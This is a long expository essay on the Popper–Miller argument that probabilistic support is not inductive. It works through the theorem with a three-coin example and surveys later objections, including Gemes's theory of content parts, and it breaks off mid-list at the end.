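# The Popper–Miller argument that probabilistic support is not inductive

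## Probabilistic support and Popper's case against induction

The Popper–Miller argument is an argument in the philosophy of science that evidence never gives a hypothesis inductive support, even when it makes the hypothesis more probable. Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that science advances by guessing and refuting, developed it with David Miller (1942–2024), a philosopher at the University of Warwick and at one time Popper's research assistant. They published it in *Nature* as a two-page paper, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller 1983). They split a hypothesis into a part that follows from the evidence and a remainder, and proved that, extreme probabilities aside, the evidence always lowers the probability of the remainder. The algebra is correct, but philosophers have argued ever since about whether it shows anything about induction.

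### Hume's problem

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general law that covers both. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses David Hume's example of inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish because bread of the same appearance always has. In his *Treatise* of 1739, and again in 1748, Hume asked what reasoning could lead from the first claim about past bread to the second about the next loaf. Logic alone can't, because there is no contradiction in the next loaf being poisonous. Experience can't either, because past bread is evidence about the next loaf only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the point in question. Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and attributed them to habit.

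Popper thought Hume's criticism of induction was unanswerable, and he gave up induction. Norton reconstructs Popper's own version of the criticism in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. If a scientist appeals to a general "principle of induction", that principle needs support from experience, because it isn't a truth of logic. But that support would be another inductive inference, which would need a higher-order principle, and so on without end. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach also accepted Hume's criticism but kept induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody had anything better, just as a man who wants fish from uncharted water may as well cast his net.

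### Conjecture, test and corroboration

In its place Popper proposed a purely deductive method, which he first set out in his *Logik der Forschung* of 1934. A scientist conjectures a theory, deduces predictions from it, and tests them as severely as possible. "All swans are white" entails that the next swan will be white, so a single black swan refutes it, but no number of white swans entails it. *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, a blog post sympathetic to Popper, says that truth flows downhill from a law to its instances, while only falsity flows back up.

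Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", a description of its past performance. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) likened a degree of corroboration to an examination mark, which sums up how hard the tests were and how well the theory did. He insisted that such a mark could not be a probability, because of the undisputed rule that adding to a statement can never make it more probable. "Ann will marry Arthur and Bob will scrape through his finals" is at most as probable as either half. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light covers everything in Augustin-Jean Fresnel's older wave theory and electromagnetism as well, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet physicists regard Maxwell's theory as better tested because there were more places where it could have failed. A scientist who wanted high probabilities would do best to go as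 little as possible beyond the evidence, and Popper thought this picture of science was both dismal and false.

If a report on past tests licenses no expectation about the next one, one can fairly ask what use it is. Popper usually answered that it guides tentative acceptance, meaning that we should work with the theory that has stood up to criticism better than its rivals. But in the same book he also grants that a well-corroborated theory is very probably "truth-like", since its successes would otherwise be an extremely improbable accident. He explained "truth-like" as agreeing well with some of the facts. If those are only the facts already tested, the claim is nearly empty, and if they include untested ones, it is hard to distinguish from induction. Norton objects instead that Popper misdescribes what scientists do. For example, when the US National Academy of Sciences set out the case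 for evolution, it reasoned from fossils and DNA to the theory and relied very little on successful predictions.

These are real difficulties for Popper's account of science, but they don't affect the 1983 theorem, which follows from the ordinary axioms of probability and doesn't rely on corroboration.

### The Bayesian answer

Those axioms belong to the other main reply to Hume, which goes back to Thomas Bayes. His essay appeared in 1764, and Henderson reports that he may have written it in direct response to Hume. A Bayesian concedes that observed cases don't entail unobserved ones, but holds that they can make them more probable, by an amount the calculus of probability determines. One starts with the hypothesis's *prior* probability, its probability before the evidence comes in, and moves to its *posterior* probability, its probability given the evidence.

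Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied the classic calculation. Suppose a gambler draws a ball from an urn a hundred times, putting it back each time, and ninety of the draws are white. If every proportion of white balls was equally probable at the outset, the probability that the next ball is white is 91/102, or about 0.89. This doesn't prove that the next ball will be white, but the gambler does seem to have learned something about it from the past draws.

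Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, state the general idea and then criticise it: evidence that fits a hypothesis drives up its probability, and this rise is supposed to justify inferring the hypothesis. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, a reply to Popper and Miller, puts it more modestly. Induction is the proper way of learning from experience, and for a Bayesian this means properly changing one's degrees of belief when evidence arrives. On either version, raising a probability is what inductive support amounts to. (Where the prior comes from is a separate worry.)

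### Three coins

A small example makes all of this exact. A bag holds three coins. One has tails on both sides, one is an ordinary fair coin with a head and a tail, and one has heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin at random and, without inspecting it, flips it twice. Three statements matter:

- *h*, the hypothesis: the coin has two heads.
- *e*, the evidence: the first flip lands heads.
- *f*, a prediction: the second flip lands heads.

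Each coin has probability 1/3, or 4/12. The ordinary coin has four equally likely results, while each trick coin has only one possible result.

| Coin | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| One of each | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 4/12 |
| Two heads | 4/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/12 |
| Total | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1 |

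Six cells have a probability above zero. These are the possible cases, and exactly one of them is true. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the cells in which it is true, so p(h) = 4/12 = 1/3. The statement *e* is true in the first two columns, so p(e) = 5/12 + 1/12 = 1/2. The statement *f* is true in the first and third, so p(f) is also 1/2. Both flips land heads only in the first column, so p(e and f) = 5/12.

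The debate's logical terms can also be defined by possible cases. One statement *entails* another if the second is true in every possible case in which the first is true. Here *h* entails *e*, because a two-headed coin can't land tails, but *e* doesn't entail *h*, because the ordinary coin can also land heads. Two statements are *equivalent* if each entails the other. A *logical truth* is a statement that is true in every possible case, such as "the first flip lands heads or it doesn't", so it carries no information about the coin or anything else.

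"Or" is inclusive here, so "*e* or *f*" is true if at least one of the two is true, and false only when both flips land tails. A statement therefore entails every "or" statement in which it is one of the alternatives. For example, "the first flip landed heads" entails "the first flip landed heads or the moon is made of cheese".

Logicians often read "if *e* then *h*" as a *material conditional*, which is false only when *e* is true and *h* is false. Read this way, it is equivalent to "*h* or not *e*". In the example, "if the first flip lands heads, the coin has two heads" is false only where the ordinary coin lands heads first, which is two cells of the middle row. It is true everywhere else, including every case in which the first flip lands tails, whatever the coin. In everyday English, "if" usually implies some connection between the two halves, but the material conditional does not. The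 remainder in Popper and Miller's theorem is a material conditional.

### What the first flip seems to teach

Now let the first flip land heads. The *conditional probability* of a statement *a* given *b* is

p(a|b) = p(a and b) / p(b).

Conditioning on *b* means striking out every cell of the table in which *b* is false, then rescaling the remaining cells so that they add up to 1. Striking out the cells in which the first flip lands tails leaves a total of 6/12. The remaining cells for the two-headed coin total 4/12, so p(h|e) = 2/3. Those in which the second flip also lands heads total 5/12, so p(f|e) = 5/6.

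The *support* that *e* gives to *h* is the change in probability:

s(h,e) = p(h|e) − p(h).

On Eells's account, a positive value means that the evidence confirms the hypothesis to that degree, zero means that it is neutral, and a negative value is *countersupport*. Popper and Miller use the same measure but question whether the support it measures is inductive.

| Statement | Prior | Posterior, given *e* | Support from *e* |
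|---|---|---|---|
| *h*: the coin has two heads | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| *f*: the second flip lands heads | 1/2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |

The probability of the two-tailed coin drops from 1/3 to 0, which is countersupport of 1/3. The probability of the ordinary coin is 1/3 both before and after the flip, so its support is zero. Exactly one of the three coins was flipped, so their probabilities always add up to 1, and the gains and losses cancel.

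The result for *f* is more striking because the second flip is a separate event that nobody has seen yet. It doesn't follow from the first flip, and the first has no physical influence on it. If the person flipping knew which coin she held, *e* would give *f* no support at all. With the ordinary coin, for example, the second flip lands heads half the time whatever the first one did. The whole rise in the probability of *f* comes from what the first flip reveals about the coin. After one head, the two-headed coin has probability 2/3 and the ordinary one 1/3, so the probability of *f* is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. This looks like learning about an unobserved flip from an observed one.

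### Why Popper wanted a proof

Popper accepted the probability calculus, so he could not answer this by rejecting the calculation. In an addendum to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, dated January 1981, he called it an undeniable fact that successful predictions raise a hypothesis's probability, provided it didn't start at zero, and complained that many people had been misled by this fact into believing in probabilistic induction. His older arguments didn't refute that belief, because a Bayesian can agree that no principle of induction has a non-circular justification and that the boldest theories are improbable, and still point to the +1/3.

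Popper needed to show from the Bayesians' own axioms that the +1/3 isn't inductive support, so that they could not reject his premises without giving up their own method. He had already stated the conclusion in the addendum, where he wrote that the evidence supports nothing in the hypothesis except the part of its content that covers the evidence and no more. If this is right, the rise in the probability of *h* is a by-product of deduction, and the calculus contains no answer to Hume. The paper with Miller supplied an exact way to divide a hypothesis into the part that covers the evidence and the rest, which the addendum lacks.

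### The debate since 1983

*A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* appeared in *Nature* in April 1983. In the abstract, Popper and Miller wrote that such proofs had been ignored ever since Hume's *Treatise* and that Popper had been producing them for more than fifty years, but that they both found this one pretty.

In August 1984 *Nature* published letters on the argument from Richard Jeffrey and I. J. Good, who criticised it, and from Isaac Levi, who on Eells's reading was trying to improve it. The journal printed Popper and Miller's answer to Jeffrey and Good alongside the letters. In 1985 the debate moved to the philosophy journals, where papers on it kept appearing into the 1990s and occasionally after that. Michael Redhead came first, with a new kind of objection. Donald Gillies defended the argument against him in 1986, and Eells joined the debate in 1988. Popper and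 Miller made their fullest reply in "Why probabilistic support is not inductive", published in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in 1987.

Few philosophers seem to have accepted the Popper–Miller argument. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* quotes Colin Howson and Allan Franklin's 1994 judgment that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" Popper and Miller's account of which part of a hypothesis goes beyond the evidence. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* derives Popper and Miller's theorem as a special case of a more general result and disputes that it was as unexpected as they claimed.

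Interest in the argument has picked up again this decade. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) defends Popper's view using a different argument from the 1981 addendum: evidence that two rival hypotheses both entail cannot change their ranking. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) treats the theorem as a version of a familiar oddity: evidence can support a hypothesis while countersupporting something that the hypothesis entails. In September 2026, Martin and colleagues gave the theorem as one reason for measuring uncertainty with possibility theory, a rival calculus in which degrees of belief don't add up the way probabilities do.

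## The theorem and the argument built on it

Popper and Miller's proof needs only the definition of conditional probability and some elementary logic, but their conclusion about induction also needs non-mathematical premises. Popper later wrote that in the summer of 1981 he had started simplifying and clarifying a new proof against probabilistic induction, presumably this one.

### Splitting the hypothesis

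Let *h* be any hypothesis and *e* any evidence with a probability above zero. Popper and Miller build two statements out of them:

- The *deduced factor* is "*h* or *e*", which follows from *e*.
- The *conditional factor* is "*h* or not *e*", which is the material conditional "if *e* then *h*".

The two factors together are equivalent to *h*. If *h* is true, both are true, because *h* is one of the alternatives in each. If *h* is false, the deduced factor is true only when *e* is true, and the conditional factor is true only when *e* is false, so they can't both be true.

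In the three-coin example, the deduced factor is "the coin has two heads or the first flip lands heads". A two-headed coin always lands heads, so this is equivalent to *e*. The conditional factor is "the coin has two heads or the first flip lands tails". Together, the two factors imply that the coin has two heads, because if the first flip landed heads, it didn't land tails.

The prediction *f* doesn't entail *e*, because the second flip can land heads when the first lands tails. The deduced factor of *f* is "at least one flip lands heads", which is weaker than *e*. Its conditional factor is "if the first flip lands heads, so does the second".

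### Why the support adds up

Adding p(a) to p(b) counts the cases in which both statements are true twice. For any two statements, therefore,

p(a and b) = p(a) + p(b) − p(a or b).

Conditional probabilities obey the same rule. Subtracting the rule for priors from the rule for posteriors gives a rule for support:

s(a and b, e) = s(a,e) + s(b,e) − s(a or b, e).

Now let *a* be the deduced factor and *b* the conditional factor. The statement "*a* or *b*" then has both *e* and "not *e*" among its alternatives, which makes it a logical truth. Its probability is 1 before and after the evidence, so its support is zero and the last term drops out:

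s(h,e) = s(h or e, e) + s(h or not e, e).

Most ways of splitting a hypothesis don't have this property. For example, "the coin has two heads" is equivalent to "the coin has two heads and the first flip lands heads". The evidence supports the first half by 1/3 and the second half by 1/2. These add up to 5/6, but the support for the whole is only 1/3. The sum is larger because the first half entails the second, so adding them counts the support for *e* twice.

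### The deduced factor gains

The evidence entails the deduced factor, so the factor's posterior probability is 1. Its support is therefore

s(h or e, e) = 1 − p(h or e).

The support that *e* gives to "*h* or *e*" is 1 minus the prior probability of "*h* or *e*", so it is never negative. It equals the prior probability that *h* and *e* are both false, since "*h* or *e*" is false only in that case and learning *e* rules it out. The support is zero only if "*h* or *e*" was already certain.

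With the two-headed coin as the hypothesis, *h* and *e* are both false whenever the first flip lands tails. Those cells of the table total 6/12, so the probability of the deduced factor rises by 1/2. With *f* as the hypothesis, *f* and *e* are both false only if both flips land tails, so the probability rises by 5/12.

### The conditional factor loses

Once *e* is known to be true, "not *e*" is false, so "*h* or not *e*" is true exactly when *h* is. Its posterior probability is therefore the same as that of *h*:

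p(h or not e | e) = p(h|e).

Before the evidence, the only cases in which the conditional factor is false are those in which *e* is true and *h* is false. Their probability is p(e) times the probability that *h* is false given *e*, so

p(h or not e) = 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)).

Subtracting this prior from the posterior gives

s(h or not e, e) = p(h|e) − 1 + p(e)(1 − p(h|e)) = −(1 − p(e))(1 − p(h|e)).

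Neither bracket in the final product can be negative, so with the minus sign in front the support is never positive. It is zero if p(e) = 1, meaning the evidence was already certain, or if p(h|e) = 1, meaning the evidence makes the hypothesis certain. Otherwise the evidence countersupports the conditional factor.

Martin and colleagues overlook these exceptions when they write that the probability of the conditional factor falls for any hypothesis and any evidence. One counterexample is the hypothesis that the coin has at least one head. If the first flip lands heads, that proves the hypothesis and raises its probability from 2/3 to 1. The conditional factor is "the coin has at least one head or the first flip lands tails", which is true in every possible case, so its probability stays at 1. The exceptions don't help a believer in induction, because a hypothesis that the evidence entails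 needs no inductive support.

The figures for the two hypotheses are:

| Statement | Prior | Posterior, given *e* | Support from *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* or *e* | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| *h* or not *e* | 5/6 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| *h*: the coin has two heads | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| *f* or *e* | 7/12 | 1 | +5/12 |
| *f* or not *e* | 11/12 | 5/6 | −1/12 |
| *f*: the second flip lands heads | 1/2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |

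In both cases the gain of the deduced factor and the loss of the conditional factor add up to +1/3.

Martin and colleagues also multiply the posteriors of the conditional and deduced factors to get the posterior of *h*. This is correct, but the deduced factor's posterior is always 1, so the product reduces to p(h|e) = p(h or not e | e). The priors don't multiply in the same way. For the two-headed coin, the product of the factors' priors is 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12, but the prior of *h* is 1/3. The argument needs the sum because a product that holds only after the evidence can't divide up the change that the evidence made.

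### Why evidence counts against "if *e* then *h*"

Seeing heads lowers the probability of the material conditional "if the first flip lands heads, the coin has two heads" from 10/12 to 4/6. Before the flip, the cases in which it lands tails contributed 6/12 to the total, because they make the conditional true whatever the coin. Seeing heads rules out those cases. That leaves 4/12 for the two-headed coin, which makes the conditional true, and 2/12 for the ordinary coin, which makes it false. The conditional's new probability is therefore 4/12 out of the remaining 6/12, or 4/6.

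The same thing happens with any hypothesis. Learning *e* removes only cases in which *e* is false. The conditional is true in all of those, so the cases in which it is false make up a larger share of what is left.

The countersupport also follows from the denial of the conditional, "the first flip lands heads and the coin doesn't have two heads", which entails *e*. Under the rule that Martin and colleagues give as the common illustration of Bayesian induction, the probability of a hypothesis that entails the evidence is divided by p(e), so it can't fall. The denial's probability rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the conditional's must fall by 1/6. The same rule raises the probability that the coin has two heads by 1/3.

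An English speaker who says "if the first flip lands heads, the coin probably has two heads" is more likely to have in mind the conditional probability p(h|e) than the probability of the material conditional. p(h|e) is 2/3 both before and after the flip, so seeing heads doesn't require anyone to change their mind about how strongly heads would indicate a two-headed coin. The probability of the material conditional falls from 5/6 to 2/3 when the flip lands heads. In general, the countersupport equals the prior probability of the material conditional minus p(h|e).

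The sign also follows from additivity with hardly any calculation. If two numbers add up to the support for *h*, and one of them is larger than that support, the other must be negative. In the example, the deduced factor gains 1/2 and *h* gains only 1/3. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* generalises this to any notion of support, probabilistic or not. If support is additive over two parts, and the deduced part always receives at least as much as the whole hypothesis, then the remaining part can't gain. On this view the theorem is close to trivial, which is a reason to suspect that any deep conclusion about induction has to come from something other than the theorem.

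### How general the result is

Popper and Miller called the result "completely general". They meant that it holds for every hypothesis and all evidence, whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, countersupports it or makes no difference to it. The three coins happen to cover all these possibilities:

| Hypothesis | Total support from *e* | Deduced factor | Conditional factor |
|---|---|---|---|
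| The coin has two heads | +1/3 | +1/2 | −1/6 |
| The coin has one of each | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| The coin has two tails | −1/3 | +1/6 | −1/2 |

In the last row, heads on the first flip refutes the hypothesis that the coin has two tails, yet the probability of the deduced factor "the coin has two tails or the first flip lands heads" still rises by 1/6. It rises only because *e* makes the second half of the factor true.

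Popper and Miller added that the countersupport is strong and increases with the content of the evidence. Popper held that less probable statements have more content, so 1 − p(e), one of the two factors in the formula, is a natural measure of the content of *e*. Less probable evidence does bring more countersupport if p(h|e) stays the same, but evidence with more content usually changes p(h|e) too. For example, the evidence that both flips land heads has more content than *e*. Its probability is 5/12, and it raises the probability of the two-headed coin to 4/5, so the countersupport is 7/12 × 1/5, or 7/60, which is less than the 1/6 from a single flip.

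If the same coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it has two heads rises to 1024/1025, and the countersupport shrinks to about 0.00065. So the remark about strength is wrong as a general claim, but this doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the sign of the countersupport.

### From the theorem to the conclusion

With its premises separated, the argument runs:

1. Every hypothesis *h* is equivalent to the conjunction of its deduced factor and its conditional factor.
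2. The support that *e* gives to *h* is the sum of its support for the two factors.
3. The support that *e* gives to the conditional factor is never positive, and it is negative unless p(e) or p(h|e) is 1.
4. The conditional factor is all of *h* that goes beyond *e*.
5. The support that *e* gives to the deduced factor is purely deductive.
6. Therefore no positive support is inductive.

Premises 1 to 3 are theorems, so a Bayesian who measures support by the difference s(h,e) must accept them. Premises 4 and 5 are philosophical. The terms "going beyond" and "purely deductive" don't appear in the axioms of probability, so no calculation can establish either premise.

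Popper and Miller wrote that their result was "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability", and that all probabilistic support is purely deductive. They didn't deny that evidence can bear inductively on a hypothesis. On Eells's reading in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, countersupport could still be inductive, in which case induction would exist but only ever count against a hypothesis.

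Applied to the coins, this gives a surprising explanation of the +1/3 that *f* gained. According to Popper and Miller, the result of the first flip deductively implies that at least one flip lands heads, which raises the probability of that claim by 5/12. The result also lowers the probability of "if the first flip lands heads, so does the second" by 1/12. The +1/3 is the deductive gain minus this loss.

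### The ground for premise 4

Popper and Miller defended premise 4 by pointing out that each factor is the weakest statement that yields *h* when joined to the other. One statement is weaker than another if the other entails it but not vice versa, so it is true in every case where the other is true and in some more.

The point about weakness is easy to prove. Suppose that some statement *x*, joined to the deduced factor, entails *h*. Then *x* must be false whenever *e* is true and *h* is false, because the deduced factor is true in those cases. The conditional factor is false only in those cases, so *x* entails it, and no weaker statement is enough to derive *h* from the deduced factor.

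The restriction to the weakest statement matters because other statements also yield *h* when combined with *e*. One is "It is one of the two trick coins", since a trick coin that lands heads must have two heads. Its probability is 2/3 both before and after the flip, so *e* doesn't countersupport it. Popper and Miller would have to reply that this statement is stronger than necessary, because it rules out an ordinary coin that lands tails first, which *e* already rules out. The statement therefore overlaps with *e*, as both entail "the first flip lands heads or it is a trick coin", which is not a logical truth.

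The conditional factor has no such overlap with *e*, because anything that both of them entail is a logical truth. Popper and Miller call two such statements *deductively independent*. In their 1987 paper, which Intellectual Mathematics quotes, they described the conditional factor as what one must add to *e* to get *h* "without duplicating anything already there".

This is a reasonable way to define the smallest addition to the evidence that yields the hypothesis. It is less clear that this addition contains everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. The two-headed hypothesis entails that the second flip will land heads. Neither *e* nor the conditional factor entails this by itself, yet a prediction about an unobserved flip seems to go beyond *e* if anything does. Most philosophers who rejected premise 4 did so because of consequences like this one. *When Probabilistic Support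 is Inductive* (1989) develops Jeffrey's remarks into a different account of "going beyond", on which typical predictions from past instances are purely inductive.

*Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* observes that a statement is deductively independent of *e* only if "not *e*" entails it. Such a statement is true in every case that learning *e* rules out, so *e* can never raise its probability. Anyone who looks for inductive support only among statements deductively independent of the evidence will therefore never find any, whatever the statements' content or probability. This negative result follows from the definition of deductive independence rather than from how evidence behaves.

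### The ground for premise 5

The argument for premise 5 is that someone who has learned *e* can derive the deduced factor from it without assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. This point is central to Gillies's 1986 defence of the Popper–Miller argument. He reasoned that since *e* entails the deduced factor, its support for that factor must be purely deductive, and any inductive support would have to appear in the conditional factor, where the support is never positive. Eells objects that the entailment fixes the factor's posterior probability at 1 but not the size of the increase, which also depends on the prior.

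It is not quite certain that Popper and Miller held premise 5 in this form. Intellectual Mathematics maintains that they never explicitly equated the support for the deduced factor with deductive support, and were less naive about this than Gillies. But it is hard to see what else would justify their claim that all probabilistic support is purely deductive. Without premise 5, they would have shown that nothing supports the conditional factor, but they would still need to characterize the positive support.

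The conclusion can be reached with only one of the two philosophical premises. Gillies's version needs premise 5 and the three theorems, but does not need a claim about which part of *h* goes beyond *e*. Intellectual Mathematics describes a version that relies on premise 4 instead. If inductive support *means* support for the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and that part is the conditional factor, then the conclusion follows from premise 3, whatever one calls the support for the deduced factor. Refuting only one of these two premises therefore does not refute the version that relies on the other.

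## Which part of a hypothesis goes beyond the evidence

According to premise 4, the conditional factor, "*h* or not *e*", is the entire part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. The Bayesian philosopher Richard Jeffrey challenged this description in his 1984 letter to *Nature*, as Eells reports in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* adds that he argued for other ways of dividing a hypothesis, in which the support for the parts doesn't add up to the support for the whole.

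### Both flips land heads

The disagreement is easiest to see when the hypothesis is explicitly a conjunction. Take "both flips land heads", which is "*e* and *f*". Its probability rises from 5/12 to 5/6 when the first flip lands heads. Someone who has seen that flip would naturally say that the hypothesis adds *f*, "the second flip lands heads". Popper and Miller say that it adds the conditional factor, "if the first flip lands heads, so does the second".

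| Candidate for what goes beyond *e* | Prior | Posterior, given *e* | Support from *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1/2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |
| If *e* then *f* | 11/12 | 5/6 | −1/12 |

A statement and its conditional factor always have equal posteriors, so the evidence moves their probabilities in opposite directions only because their priors differ. The two statements differ in truth value only if both flips land tails, which makes *f* false and the conditional true. That outcome has prior probability 5/12, the gap between 1/2 and 11/12. Seeing heads on the first flip rules it out, which raises the probability of *f* and lowers that of the conditional. Before either flip has landed, someone who predicts heads on the second therefore risks being wrong if both land tails, a risk that asserting only the conditional avoids.

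Popper and Miller can object that *f* is not a proper remainder because the support for *e* and the support for *f* don't add up to the support for the whole hypothesis. The first flip supports *e* by 1/2 and *f* by 1/3, a total of 5/6, but it supports the whole hypothesis by only 5/12. The surplus is the support for "at least one flip lands heads", which *e* and *f* both entail, so the critic seems to have counted it twice.

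But the gains in probability also fail to add up when the second half of the hypothesis gains nothing. Let *g* be the statement that a different coin, known to be fair, lands heads. The first flip has no bearing on *g*, so the probability of *g* stays at 1/2. The probability of "*e* and *g*" rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4, while *e* gains 1/2. The conjunction gains less than *e* because it is true only if *g* is also true, and the probability of *g* is 1/2. The failure to add up is therefore not evidence that *f* is the wrong remainder.

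### Consequences that follow from neither factor

Premise 4 leaves out many consequences besides *f*. A consequence of *h* follows from the deduced factor only if it is true in every case where *e* is true, and from the conditional factor only if it is true in every case where *e* is false. A consequence that is false in at least one case of each kind therefore follows from neither factor.

The three-coin example has six possible cases. If equivalent statements count as one and logical truths are left out, the hypothesis that the coin has two heads has 31 consequences. Seven follow from the deduced factor and three from the conditional factor. The other 21, including *f* and the hypothesis itself, follow only from the two factors together. The proportion that needs both factors grows quickly with the number of cases. For a hypothesis that rules out ten cases in which *e* is true and ten in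 which it is false, 99.8 per cent of the consequences follow from neither factor alone.

Some of the consequences that follow from neither factor alone clearly matter, though counting them doesn't show this. Intellectual Mathematics gives an example from geometry. The hypothesis is Euclid's geometry, and the evidence is that all of Euclid's axioms hold except the parallel postulate, which fails. The deduced factor then consists of the other axioms, and the conditional factor is "if the other axioms hold, so does the parallel postulate". Pythagoras' theorem is a consequence of Euclid's geometry, but it needs both the other axioms and the parallel postulate, so it follows from neither factor alone. The evidence doesn't entail the theorem either, so it would be strange to deny that the theorem goes beyond the evidence.

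### The reply from shared content

Popper and Miller answered Jeffrey in 1984 and returned to this objection in 1987. In the later reply, which Intellectual Mathematics quotes, they admitted that their critics had the facts right. They still called the objection "devoid of merit" because, they argued, nobody had produced a case of positive support without some deductive dependence, meaning some consequence that the evidence and the hypothesis share. The prediction *f* is not such a case, since it shares "at least one flip lands heads" with *e*.

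Popper and Miller were right that positive support always comes with a shared consequence. But the critics objected that *f* goes beyond *e* and doesn't follow from the conditional factor, which can be true even if *f* and *e* share a consequence. Intellectual Mathematics accuses Popper and Miller of defending a different and much easier claim, which seems fair.

Sharing a consequence also explains very little, because almost any two statements share one. The evidence *e* shares the consequence "*e* or *g*" with *g*, the statement about the unconnected fair coin, but does not support *g*. Evidence can even count against a statement with which it shares a consequence. Suppose a bag holds two white balls and two black ones, and you draw two without putting the first back. "The first ball is white" and "the second ball is white" both entail "at least one ball is white", yet learning that the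 first is white lowers the probability that the second is white from 1/2 to 1/3.

A better version of the reply would compare how much content the statements share. Popper and Miller take the shared content of two statements to be the content of "one or the other". They measure content as 1 minus the probability, so *f* has a content of 1/2. The probability of "*e* or *f*" is 7/12, so *f* shares 5/12 with *e*. Five sixths of *f* would then already be in *e*, leaving only 1/12 for *f* to add. *e* contains only half of *g*, so the statement that gains from the evidence does share more with it.

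Each pair consists of two statements about separate flips, neither of which entails the other, so the logical relations within the pairs are the same. *e* contains more of *f* than of *g* only because heads on the first flip makes heads on the second more probable. In general, the proportion of a statement's content that *e* contains is greater than 1 − p(e) exactly when *e* supports the statement. The measure thus counts what we learn about the second flip from the first as content that the two statements shared from the start, and a believer in induction has no reason to count it that way.

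Mura (2008), in *Can Logical Probability Be Viewed as a Measure of Degrees of Partial Entailment?*, identifies the assumption responsible. He gives four axioms for the amount of content that a statement has beyond *e*:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero for a logical truth.
3. If a statement together with *e* entails a second statement, the second has no more content beyond *e* than the first.
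4. The content of a conjunction beyond *e* is the content of one half beyond *e*, plus the content of the other half beyond both *e* and the first half.

Popper and Miller's measure satisfies all four axioms, so the dispute depends on a fifth, about when two statements have no content in common. For Popper and Miller, this happens only if it is a logical truth that at least one of the statements is true. Mura finds this unacceptable, because "Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo" would then share content with a statement of the population of Chicago in 1990.

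He requires only that the two statements be logically independent in a strict sense he calls "separable", and shows that this fixes the measure except for the choice of unit. The measure is the logarithm of a special "deductive" probability, which need not match anyone's degrees of belief. If *e* and *f* are separable and each has a deductive probability of 1/2, each has one unit of content and together they have two. On this measure, all of the content of *f* goes beyond the evidence *e*.

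### The demand for a better definition

Popper and Miller's second reply was that their critics should say what the excess content of a hypothesis is if it isn't the conditional factor. Miller wrote in 1990 that this was a problem for people who believe in induction, not for him and Popper.

The critics could have declined to supply their own definition, since a counterexample can refute a definition without replacing it. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* goes further and argues that the demand for a replacement begs the question, because additivity already rules out any remainder that gains. In the example of the two flips, *e* gains 1/2 and the whole hypothesis gains 5/12, so any proposed remainder must receive −1/12.

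Still, the demand is reasonable if it doesn't insist on additivity. "Both flips land heads" divides obviously into two halves, but most hypotheses don't, and a critic who talks about the "natural" excess ought to be able to say how to find it. Several philosophers have tried. Colin Howson and Allan Franklin offered a Bayesian account in *A Bayesian Analysis of Excess Content and the Localisation of Support* (1985). Mura proposed a measure of the inductive component of an inference in *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive*, and the step from *e* to *f* is a small example of the predictions he counted as purely inductive. Andrew Elby also tried in 1994, and *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* finds his case for other divisions convincing.

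### Gemes's definition of a content part

Gemes (1994), in *A New Theory of Content I*, gives a definition detailed enough to test on the coins. Popper and Rudolf Carnap, the leading advocate of inductive logic, both assumed that the content of a statement is the set of all its consequences, usually leaving out logical truths. Gemes argues against this view, on which even the theory of relativity shares content with Dianetics, the system of therapy invented by L. Ron Hubbard.

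Gemes shows that treating every logical consequence of a hypothesis as part of it causes problems in many areas of the philosophy of science. Suppose a theory gains support whenever one of its observable consequences turns out to be true. Newton's second law entails "Newton's second law holds or Sydney has a harbour bridge", so seeing the bridge would support the law, and it would support the law's denial equally well. Similarly, a white raven would support "all ravens are black or this raven is white", which would count as part of "all ravens are black".

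Gemes points out that forbidding the step from a statement to an "or" statement that contains it doesn't solve the problem if equivalent statements are to have the same content. "*f*" is equivalent to "(*e* or *f*) and *f*", so we can still rewrite "*f*" that way and detach "*e* or *f*".

He looks instead for consequences that somebody has weakened needlessly. Call a sentence elementary if it isn't built out of other sentences with "and", "or", "not" or "if". A statement *a* is then a *basic content part* of a statement *b* under three conditions:

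1. Neither *a* nor *b* is a logical truth or a contradiction.
2. *b* entails *a*.
3. There is some way of wording *a* such that no stronger consequence of *b* uses only the elementary sentences in that wording.

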